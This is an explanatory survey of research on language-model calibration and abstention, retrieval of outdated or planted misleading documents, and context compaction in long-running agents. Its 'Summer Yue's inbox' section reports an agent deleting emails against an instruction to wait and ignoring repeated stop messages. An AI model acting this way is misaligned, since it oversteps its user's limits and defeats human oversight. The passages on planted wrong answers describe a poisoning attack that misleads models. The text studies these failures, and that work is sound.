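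A system prompt can help without further training. When the researchers used one to describe the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstention. The researchers doubt that this improves a model's underlying ability to reason about uncertainty, but the change in behavior may be what matters to a company running a service.

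### Stated confidence when the right answer is absent

AbstentionBench counts abstentions but doesn't measure how confident models are when they answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measures both on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It replaces the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which becomes the right choice.

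| Model | Accuracy, original options | Confidence, original options | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 0.90 | 37% | 0.87 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.99 | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |

The study also tested Llama 3 8B, which abstained 16% of the time. The table omits this model because the paper reports more confident errors than total errors for it.

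GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was more useful for catching wrong answers. A program that rejected every answer with a confidence of 0.8 or less would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. The program would probably also have rejected many of GPT-5's right answers to the original questions, where its average confidence was only 0.81. GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points while its accuracy fell by 64, so it was still badly overconfident.

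This is weaker evidence about missing patient details than the paper suggests. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the tester removes vitamin C from the options. The question still contains all the information needed to answer it, so a model that knows the answer might reasonably pick the closest remaining option rather than say that the information is insufficient. It would have been fairer to offer "none of the above" as an option.

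In another part of the study, the researchers left the options unchanged and added warnings that clinical details might be missing, although none were. Confidence hardly changed, even with the strongest warning, and accuracy hardly changed either. A well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence the same under these conditions, but the paper treats the lack of change as a failure. Testing whether models respond to missing details requires removing details from the questions.

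### When the prompt covers part of the question

Real questions often have several parts, and the supplied material may answer only some of them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this with five three-part questions on subjects such as British visas and university admission. One asked whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the applicant needs and whether an average of 70% is enough. Each question came with six selections of reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts.

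Some selections made it easy for the model to draw a conclusion that the material didn't support. For example, one set of visa rules said that applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the main applicant. It didn't say what the surcharge covers, so a reader might wrongly assume that paying it makes all healthcare free.

The first version of the prompt described the material only as reference material. Another version added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question that the material didn't cover.

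| Share of parts | Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5, instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts that the model answered anyway | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts that the model declined to answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

With the instruction, the models almost never filled gaps. Llama abstained needlessly slightly more often, while Claude showed no such increase. Claude had no instruction to leave gaps open in the first two columns, so those results don't show that it was unable to recognise them.

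An answer counted as unsupported even if it was true, so these figures aren't error rates. A user of an immigration service would still want to know which sentences came from the official rules and which from the model's memory, because rules change.

The remaining errors were harder to spot. The material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but a model answered that the required score is 6.5. In another case, a model answered "no" without qualification when the material said that many job sites prohibit bots. The user gets an answer that seems to come from the source but is more certain than the source.

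These errors are also hard for automatic judges to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the answers in the table, including its own. With the instruction, it found an added claim in 2% of covered parts for Claude Haiku and 8% for Llama. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, those shares rose to 17% and 19%. Changing the judge also removed Claude Haiku's overall lead over Llama in the version without the instruction.

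This was a small pilot. One person wrote the 30 cases and the scoring rules, and also labelled the answers used to check the judges. The study didn't measure confidence. The large effect of the instruction is still convincing because it appeared with both judges and both models.

### Checking whether the prompt is sufficient

A system can separately check whether the prompt contains enough information for a definite answer, rather than rely on the answering model to notice a gap. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, credits Joren and colleagues' *Sufficient Context* (2025) with formally defining this idea. Joren and colleagues found that even strong models often invent an answer when the context is insufficient. According to Mohammadi, their method labels each prompt sufficient or insufficient, and partial coverage counts as insufficient. A service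 that abstained on every insufficient prompt would therefore refuse to give the English score just because the material didn't mention the 70% average. It could avoid this by checking each part of the question separately.

Sufficiency isn't the same as confidence. A model can misread a complete document, and it can know the answer to a question even if the search returned nothing useful. A system can combine the two with a basic rule of probability, much like the averaging over possible contexts described earlier:

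confidence = s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₀

Here s is the probability that the prompt is sufficient, c₁ is the chance that the model answers correctly when it is, and c₀ is the chance when it isn't. A tester can estimate c₁ and c₀ from pairs of complete and incomplete questions.

Suppose a check gives a probability of 0.3 that the prompt contains a company's rule on carrying over leave. The model answers 95% of such questions correctly with the rule and 10% without it, so its confidence should be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.36. For a question about the capital of France, the model might be right 99% of the time with or without a relevant document, so its confidence should be 0.99 whatever probability the check gives. A system that abstained whenever that probability was low would needlessly refuse to answer the question about France.

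If a model abstains whenever a check flags a prompt as incomplete, the share of its abstentions that are needless depends on how often prompts are incomplete. For example, a check might catch 90% of incomplete prompts and wrongly flag 10% of complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are incomplete, it flags 90 incomplete prompts and 90 complete ones, so half of its warnings are false. If 300 are incomplete, it flags 270 incomplete prompts and 70 complete ones, so about a fifth are false.

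Setiawan tested how an instruction to abstain when the context was insufficient affected three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 1,000 questions, with five retrieved passages per question. When the passages contained the answer, the instruction reduced the share of questions answered from 92% to 79%. In 378 cases, a model abstained with the instruction but answered without it. 54% of those answers were wrong, so the instruction prevented about 205 wrong answers and lost about 173 right ones. That is worthwhile for medical advice, but probably not for a quiz.

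### Why a sufficiency check misses wrong documents

Setiawan also tested the same questions with misleading passages. One question was who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". A program replaced the right name, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer in a passage about the singer, and mixed the passage with four others that didn't contain the answer, so the models should have abstained.

When instructed to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered no more than 1% of questions whose passages lacked the answer. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 42%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% gave the right one. A passage with a planted name, such as Anne Archer, seems to contain enough information to answer the question.

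The table compares this instruction with other methods. The last column shows the share of questions where a method abstained even though the model had answered correctly under the simple instruction.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages | Right answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58% | 92% | 0% |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 42% | 79% | 0% by definition |
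| Reason about sufficiency first | 38% | 79% | 5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13% | 33% | 50% |
| Check passages against an answer from memory | 14% | 55% | 31% |

Reasoning about sufficiency helped little. The last two methods also had the model answer from memory, without any passages. One abstained if this answer disagreed with the one given with passages, and the other used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted it. Each method applied its test only when the model was at least 50% confident in its answer from memory.

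The checks caught many more misleading passages but lost a large share of the good answers. They also didn't help the models' stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. When answers were ranked by confidence, the average error rate was slightly higher with the checks (0.45) than with the simple instruction (0.43).

Comparing a document with what the model learned in training works especially badly when that information is old. In the earlier example of an invented club, Adams was coach until 2019, Brown was coach until 2024, and Clark has been coach since. The model's training data end in 2022, so its stored answer is Brown. The table shows how a simple comparison would treat three genuine articles if someone asked for the current coach.

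| Date of article | Coach in the article | Coach in the model's memory | Result of the check | Correct today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adams | Brown | Abstain | Clark |
| 2022 | Brown | Brown | Answer "Brown" | Clark |
| 2025 | Clark | Brown | Abstain | Clark |

The check rightly rejects the 2018 article, but it accepts the 2022 article because it is as old as the model's memory. The check also rejects the only article with the current answer. Disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong or out of date, but not which one.

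### How much an outdated document can do

Setiawan's misleading passages were artificial, but genuine documents can also become misleading when their advice is later reversed. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required courts for four decades to defer to federal agencies on unclear laws.

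The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. They then added a short statement of the old advice, based on an official source, and counted how many answers became wrong. The table shows the results on medical questions for different prompt wordings.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with its year | 37% | 30% |
| Document with its year, labelled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
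| Document with its year, and an instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
| Both the label and the instruction | 76% | 66% |

Even without an instruction, one outdated document made about a third of the correct answers wrong. These percentages come from only 51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama, so those in the first row have margins of error of about 13 points. The effect of the instruction is clearer because, for each model, it made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

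The models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. This is a stronger instruction than Mohammadi's, which was to answer only from the supplied material, but a model that obeys either instruction will repeat an old rule in that material. So an instruction that prevents invented answers when material is missing can cause errors when material is outdated. Mohammadi's study couldn't show this because it treated the supplied rules as correct.

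Larger models weren't consistently safer. With the instruction, the rate for medical questions was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 85% for Qwen2.5-72B. Software questions were less affected, with rates from 17% to 35% across four models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is much stronger, answering between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without documents, depending on the subject. Adding a single outdated document to each question still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. In the other subjects, it overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on platform rules. The paper doesn't say whether the prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow the document. It may have, because the 89% rate is close to those of the large Llama and Qwen models with that instruction.

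When the researchers supplied the current advice instead, six open models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. Users usually want a model to follow the documents it is given, and retrieval relies on this to correct outdated weights, but it is difficult for a model to follow only the documents that still apply.

The documents in this test were also much shorter than real ones, each giving a year and a recommendation in about one sentence. A full guideline might mention a review date or older evidence, which could make its age more obvious, but it might also look more authoritative.

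The study recorded the models' answers but not their stated confidence, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5's confidence fell when it abandoned a correct answer. If its confidence did fall, a confidence threshold could catch some of these errors.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

When a document contains a surprising claim, a model could consider whether the fact is likely to have changed since its training cutoff. An athlete may have joined a new team, but their birthplace can't have changed. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models use this distinction in *When Facts Change*. They collected 2,380 facts from Wikidata that changed in 2025 and a similar number that can't change, then had a language model write a short passage about each one.

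The passages about changed facts were true, such as one saying that the baseball player Juan Soto had joined the New York Mets. The passages about fixed facts were false, such as one giving Soto's birthplace as Havana instead of Santo Domingo. A model should generally accept the true passages and, if it has learned the correct fact, reject the false ones. The table shows how often four models repeated the claims in each kind of passage. In the "with dates" columns, the prompt also gave today's date and the model's cutoff, and asked the model to consider whether the answer could change.

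| Model | True update | True update, with dates | False birthplace or similar | False birthplace or similar, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5% | 78.5% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 71.6% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 74.5% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

Without dates or a request to consider change in the prompt, only GPT-OSS-120B accepted true updates more often than false claims about fixed facts, and the difference was small. Adding them made three of the four models better at accepting updates but didn't make the models noticeably better at rejecting false claims.

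Wallat and colleagues report that whether a model could answer correctly without the passage had little effect on how often it accepted the passage. Some of the false answers are still understandable, because a model that has not learned where someone was born has little basis for doubting a passage that names a city. Without a passage, GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly for only 57% of the fixed facts and Qwen3-8B for 43%.

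The models often considered whether a fact could change but didn't use this to settle the conflict. An automatic judge found that GPT-OSS-120B considered it in 79% of its reasoning about fixed facts, but used it to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. For changed facts, the shares were 91% and 63%. So a model may note in its reasoning that birthplaces are permanent and still accept a false one.

### Dates and periods of validity

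A document's date shows when someone wrote it, but not whether it still applies. A ten-year-old law may still be in force, and last month's price list may already be out of date. To separate a document's age from whether it still applies, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a known end date and gave each model the same document twice, once with the question set at a time when the document still applied and once with it set after the document had expired. A model should choose the old answer in the first version and the new answer in the second.

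The table shows how much less often each model chose the old answer after the document had expired. A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that ignored the date would score zero.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

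Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the two large models switched answers almost perfectly.

The task is much easier when the prompt gives the end date, because the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers found that the parts of the network used for this also help with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number is above a threshold. Without the end date, the model has to know that the advice later changed. It can't know this if the change came after its training, so part of the low score reflects missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

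Someone therefore has to record when a document expires, and its author often can't do this in advance. For example, a guideline's end date usually becomes known only when a newer one replaces it. The person who adds the new guideline to a collection should also add an end date to the old one.

Ordinary software can easily compare dates, so if a question is about the present, a program can remove expired documents before the model sees them. This is especially sensible with small models, which did badly even when they had the end date.

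If nobody has recorded a document's end date, asking the model separately whether the document is current may still help. Researchers gave two small models a document and both dates, and asked whether the advice was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of 87 current documents "current", but only 10 of 87 outdated ones. A program that sent a person every document not labelled "current" would have caught 77 outdated documents, with one false alarm.

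That result may overstate how well the model detects outdated documents, because it could have flagged them just for being older. A fair test would include old advice that still applies. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all the outdated documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the current ones.

Recognising a doubtful document didn't stop the models from using it. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, Qwen gave a wrong or unclear answer in 36 of the 49 cases where it had called the document uncertain. The program, rather than the model, should therefore act on the warning by removing the document or searching for a newer one.

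### Ranking newer documents higher

A search tool can also favour newer documents. Ordinary retrieval ranks texts by how closely they match the question, and an outdated guideline may match as well as the current one. Ahmed and colleagues used this score instead:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has wording about replacing earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were correct, the new ranking reduced the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law.

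This still left rates between 53% and 61%. Choosing one of the three documents at random would give about 67% if the model always followed it, so the new ranking was only a modest improvement on chance. One possible reason is that, in a collection covering 1990 to 2025, a five-year difference in date changes the score by only 0.07, which an outdated document can make up for with a slightly closer match to the question.

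The method also depends on accurate dates. It made little difference without dates, and when the dates were wrong, the ranking never chose the current document. Dates could easily be wrong if a website shows the day it last updated a page's layout, or if a program records the day it downloaded a file. Even with correct dates, the newest text isn't always the right one, since a recent article may repeat an outdated rule.

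### A worked prompt

The following prompt applies these findings to an invented company. Employees have asked how much leave they can carry into next year, and the system has found a current rule for full-time staff but only an expired one for part-time staff.

> **Today's date:** 7 October 2026<br>
> **Document A:** Leave policy for full-time staff, valid from 1 January 2026 with no end date. The personnel office last confirmed it on 1 October 2026. Text: "Full-time staff can carry over up to three days, with their manager's approval."<br>
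> **Document B:** Leave policy for part-time staff, valid from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025. Text: "Part-time staff can carry over up to two days."<br>
> **Missing:** A search of the staff handbook today did not find the current policy for part-time staff.<br>
> **Question:** How many days of leave can full-time and part-time staff carry into 2027?<br>
> **Instructions:** Answer each part separately, using only documents that are valid today. If none covers a part, say what is missing and do not fill the gap from memory. You may mention an expired rule if you give its dates. Keep any conditions or exceptions. For each definite answer, give the probability from 0 to 100 that it is correct today.

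A good reply would say that full-time staff can carry over up to three days if their manager approves, and that the current rule for part-time staff is missing. It might add that the part-time limit was two days in 2025, and it would suggest asking the personnel office. It would give a probability only for the full-time rule, because a probability next to an abstention could mean confidence in the old limit or confidence that the rule is missing.

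The line about missing material is the hardest to produce automatically, because it requires knowing what information a complete answer needs. A leave service could keep a short list of required details, such as the type of contract, the country and the year, and check whether the documents cover each one. For open questions, the line could come from a separate check of whether the documents are sufficient, although this check will sometimes miss a gap or report one that doesn't exist.

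The last confirmation date matters because Document A has no end date. Suppose such policies change every two years on average, at a constant rate. If nobody had checked this one since 1 January, the chance that it still applied would be exp(−0.5 × 0.76), or about 0.68. A check six days ago raises this to about 0.99. The policy could still change before the end of the year, so a careful reply would also include the date the personnel office last confirmed it.

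The evidence for the parts of this prompt comes from separate experiments, most of which didn't measure confidence. Anyone who adopts the prompt should test it on the three versions of the leave question described earlier, and also without the "Missing" line and the end date of Document B, because a real system will sometimes fail to supply them.

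## Context lost during long tasks

An agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or deleting an email. A long task can produce more text than the model can take in at once. Most agents then replace the older text with a summary, often with no sign to the model of what was left out.

### How the history outgrows the window

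A model's context window is the largest input it can process in one call. The agent has to send everything the model needs with each call, so the input grows as the task goes on.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and most of its competitors use. The first input contains standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the reply and the result to the input, and calls the model again. When a reply contains no tool calls, the agent shows it to the user and waits for the next message.

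Suppose a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The model reads the file, writes a correction and runs the tests. After these three calls, the input contains the whole file, the correction and a long test report, and the task may be far from finished.

Agents deal with this by compaction, which means replacing a long working history with a shorter summary or selection. The usual version works like this:

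1. The agent notices that its history has passed a threshold, such as 95% of the context window.
2. It sends the history to a language model with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
3. The summary replaces the history, sometimes with the latest messages attached.
4. The task continues, and new replies and tool results build up after the summary.
5. At the next threshold, the agent summarises the old summary together with the new material.

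If the first summary omits a detail, all later ones will lack it too, unless the agent comes across it again. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Some agents truncate instead, deleting the oldest messages.

Many agents compact their context long before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their input grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

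The agent often keeps the full transcript in storage, but going back to it at every step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at Claude Fable 5 prices, condensing a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes.

### Why the model can't see the loss

Suppose two people ask an agent to tidy their inboxes. The first tells it to wait for approval before deleting anything, and the second lets it delete messages without asking. After a few hours, compaction reduces both sessions to the same summary: "The user wants the inbox tidied. 400 of 3,000 messages sorted. Continue with January."

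From then on, the model receives the same input in both sessions. It is equally likely to delete a message in either, and equally confident that it may. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put the argument in symbols. If H₁ and H₂ are the two histories and C is the compaction, then:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Some pairs like this must exist, because there are far fewer short texts than long ones. A longer summary lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The model writing the summary also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details the task will need.

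The argument applies only to what the model can work out from the summary. An agent can still reread a file or check the inbox again. Summaries are dangerous when they seem complete. A summary might instead mention that the user gave an instruction about deleting but not what it was, in which case the gap is visible, as it is when a document is missing.

The model's confidence can reflect only the summary, so the best it can do is average over the histories that could have produced that summary. Suppose 30% of users tell the agent to wait and the rest let it delete freely. If compaction drops the instruction to wait in 20% of cases, then 6% of all users have given an instruction that is no longer there. Among summaries with no such instruction, the chance that the user gave one is:

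0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70) = 0.08

So the model's confidence that it is allowed to delete should be about 0.92. A model that treats the summary as complete would be almost certain, and wrong for 8% of these users. The summary doesn't contain the 20% figure, so someone has to measure it separately. Asking the model several times doesn't help, because every answer relies on the same summary.

Summaries can lose much more information than their length requires. Tirmazi's team gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure designed for such questions, did much better at the same size. A control experiment showed that the compaction caused the errors. But few real tasks depend on remembering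 thousands of arbitrary items, so the result doesn't show how often an agent forgets an instruction.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent started deleting messages anyway. Her screenshots show a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., then ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

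Yue says compaction removed her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible but rests on her word. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet couldn't independently verify what happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to her.

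Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A leftover instruction like that could have led the agent to delete messages even if it still had her request to wait.

Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop. It may have been running the loop described above, which doesn't read new messages until the model stops calling tools. The agent later admitted that it had broken her rule, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since it could have learned the rule from her complaints.

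Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling an audience at Mobile World Congress that it had deleted the entire inbox.

If Yue is right about the cause, her weeks of successful tests provided no evidence about this failure, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Tests of an agent need tasks long enough to trigger compaction, or a compaction threshold low enough for shorter tasks to reach.

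### What agents do after compaction

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu et al., 2026) tested how compaction changes an agent's next action. The tests used the model MiniMax-M3 with a version of OpenClaw's compaction code on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps.

Researchers tested the last decision before an agent ended its run. They gave the model the summary, a truncated history or the full history, and sampled ten next actions with each. The table shows how often the model chose to stop when the limit was about 2,000 tokens.

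| What the model received | Stopped | Stopped in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Truncated history | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

With the summary, the model often kept working when it should have stopped. The agent had stopped at this point in the original runs, so the 44.6% also suggests that the decision depended heavily on chance. Min and colleagues think a summary can make it unclear how far the agent has got, while the raw messages show the order of events.

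Truncation isn't better overall, though. At the tightest limit, agents completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncated histories. At the three looser limits, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better, probably because agents in AppWorld can look up most lost information again.

A separate test sampled 24 next actions at each decision point, without carrying them out, and measured how far their distribution was from the one under the full history. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. For example, if the model would finish 80% of the time with the full history and 50% with the summary, and otherwise search again, the distance would be 0.3.

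The average distance was 0.149 when the model received an old summary plus the latest events word for word, 0.233 when the summary included those events, and 0.289 when they were missing. Summarising the latest events therefore reduced the distance only about 40% as much as providing them in full.

The researchers also let agents continue for up to five actions from the same point, with and without compaction. Compaction added about 11 blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step. With compaction, agents also repeated more of their earlier actions, especially from the second step on.

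Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested whether agents could finish tasks after their history was replaced with a summary. They took 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted each task partway through and had 12 models each compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the highest rate of the 12 models.

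Factors other than lost information also affect these scores. An agent can fail a task it has already solved three times, and the agent was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had used. This table shows that the effect of compaction also depended on where the agent's progress was stored.

| Point of interruption | Web research, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, with neither history nor summary |
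|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In web research, most of the findings exist only in the history, so a later interruption can lose more of them. In programming, the agent's edits are already saved in the files. When interrupted a quarter of the way through, the agent did slightly better without a summary.

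Failed runs in which the summary had left out something critical were 18 percentage points more likely to include repeated work than other failed runs. Distorted summaries had a different effect, and some turned tentative evidence into a settled conclusion. Suppose the history lists Tom as a possible answer with one clue unchecked, but the summary gives Tom as the answer. A model that relies on the summary will be too confident even if its reasoning is sound, because it no longer has the text showing that a clue was unchecked.

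*Slipstream* gives real examples of distorted summaries. In one, a coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke. But omissions accounted for roughly 90% of the failures caused by compaction in that study.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, were training a model to work in a computer terminal when an accidental mismatch between the context limit and the requested summary length made 98.3% of full-summary attempts fail. The agents continued with a short fragment of their history and repeated finished work. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. Training kept producing runs and rewards, so the problem was easy to miss. There was no controlled comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the extra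 turns.

None of these three studies (Min's, *CompAct-Bench* and *T1*) reports how confident the agents were. *T1* discusses calibration, but only of a separate network that predicts rewards during training. There is good evidence that compaction changes what agents do, but these studies don't show whether the agents' confidence falls when it should. A tester could find out by asking the model for the probability that its task is finished, once with the summary and once with the full history, and scoring both estimates against whether the task was finished.

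### Comparing the next decision

The most direct way to check a summary is to see whether the model would do the same thing with it as with the full history. *Slipstream* does this by letting the agent continue with its full history for about two to four steps while another copy of the model writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary supports the plan and contains the facts that the agent used in those steps. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

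In tests with two open models, this raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points compared with ordinary compaction. The gain came from the judge, since running the two processes side by side without it hardly changed accuracy. Judging and repairs took less than 1% of the total time, and the tasks finished faster because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. But the system needs spare computing power to run both processes at once, and it must start before the context window is full.

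The main weakness is that some errors appear too late. In web research, the first signs of trouble all appeared within two steps, but in programming, 12% of them took more than three. An instruction such as Yue's could take even longer to matter. If compaction happened while the agent was still sorting messages, its next few steps would look the same with or without the instruction to wait.

Min and colleagues use a similar comparison to improve the summarising prompt in advance. They count how many extra blocked or repeated actions each summary causes, then use the best and worst summaries to rewrite the prompt. On 168 test tasks, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 71.4% of the time with OpenClaw's prompt, 77.1% with the rewritten prompt and 85.7% without compaction. The researchers acknowledge that their count may miss silent errors. For example, an agent that wrongly deletes a thousand different emails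 might have no blocked or repeated actions.

### Quizzing the summary

A check that takes less work is to ask the agent questions whose answers the summary must contain. For an email agent, one might be "What must you do before deleting a message?" Each question takes one short request, plus the time to write it. The quiz should run on a copy of the session, because otherwise the question could remind the agent of the rule.

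It is best to test the quiz on pairs of histories, one with the instruction to wait and one without, because a model that always answers "ask the user first" would pass on the first history even if the summary had dropped the instruction. If a model gives the same answer for both, the summary has probably lost the difference between them, or the model is ignoring it.

A quiz can cover only what its author expects to matter. The author can easily anticipate a standing rule about deletion, but not every clue that a research agent might need. *Slipstream* makes a similar criticism of methods that compare a summary with its source, because they weight every fact equally, whether or not the agent will use it.

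### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The agent can also keep standing instructions in a separate block and copy them word for word into every input. This uses a little of the context window and prevents the loss that Yue described, but it doesn't protect anything else. *CompAct-Bench* kept both the system prompt and the task instructions intact, and agents still failed more than 40% of the time.

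*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system that never removes anything the user wrote. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and fixed rules delete old material when context space runs out, starting with actions whose results are already saved. No model writes a summary, so the process can't introduce invented facts.

The method depends on the agent labelling its work correctly, and frequent deletions can raise costs by preventing the service from reusing earlier computation. The evidence so far is a single session in which an agent completed 89 tasks with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions.

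A model may not follow an instruction that is still in its context. The instruction can also go out of date, for example if the user says "wait" in the morning and "go ahead" in the afternoon. It is safer for ordinary software to block hard-to-undo actions without the user's approval, because the block works even if the model has lost the instruction.

### Logging what was dropped

Recording what each compaction removed takes little extra work, since agents often already store the full transcript. A program could list the user messages, file names and figures that don't appear in the new summary. The list helps a person find out afterwards why an agent went wrong, but it will be long and most of it won't matter.

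The log is more useful if the summary refers to it. A line such as "two user messages omitted, saved in file 7" would let the model tell the two inbox sessions apart if the second user had sent only one message. It would also give the model a reason to look up the missing messages or be less confident. But the model still has to decide to look, and it must reprocess any text it retrieves, which takes time and space in its context window.

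Chai and colleagues lessen this problem by storing the results of the model's earlier computation as well as the text, and loading the relevant parts when needed. On long programming tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. The method requires control over how the model runs, which most companies that rent a model from a commercial service don't have.

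## Confidence in intermediate outputs and human checking

An agent on a long task produces many intermediate outputs, such as retrieved facts, summaries and plans, and a person rarely has time to check them all. Confidence ratings could help the person choose which ones to check. But a rating given partway through a task may be a poor predictor of whether the task will succeed, and the agent can give an outdated fact a high rating.

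### Confidence in a step and in a task

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration. Confidence in a step is calibrated if 80% of the steps rated 0.8 achieve their own goal, such as finding the right document. Confidence in a task is an estimate, made during the work, of the chance that the whole task will succeed. It is calibrated if, at each point in the work, 80% of the attempts rated 0.8 go on to succeed. Each point is assessed separately so that errors in early and late estimates can't cancel out.

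Multiplying step confidences might seem a natural way to get confidence in the task. If a task needs ten steps, each has a 0.95 chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

But steps often depend on the same information. Suppose an agent works out how much leave ten employees can carry over, uses one policy document for all of them, and makes no arithmetic mistakes. The results are then either all right or all wrong. If the policy has a 0.95 chance of still being in force, each result has a 0.95 chance of being right, and so does the full set of ten. If the policy's chance is only 0.45, the chance that all ten are right is also 0.45, whatever confidence the agent stated.

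| Ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 0.95 | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, each right 95% of the time | 0.60 |
| The same, but the agent finds and repairs half of its errors | 0.78 |
| One shared premise with a 0.95 chance of being current | 0.95 |
| One shared premise with a 0.45 chance of being current | 0.45 |

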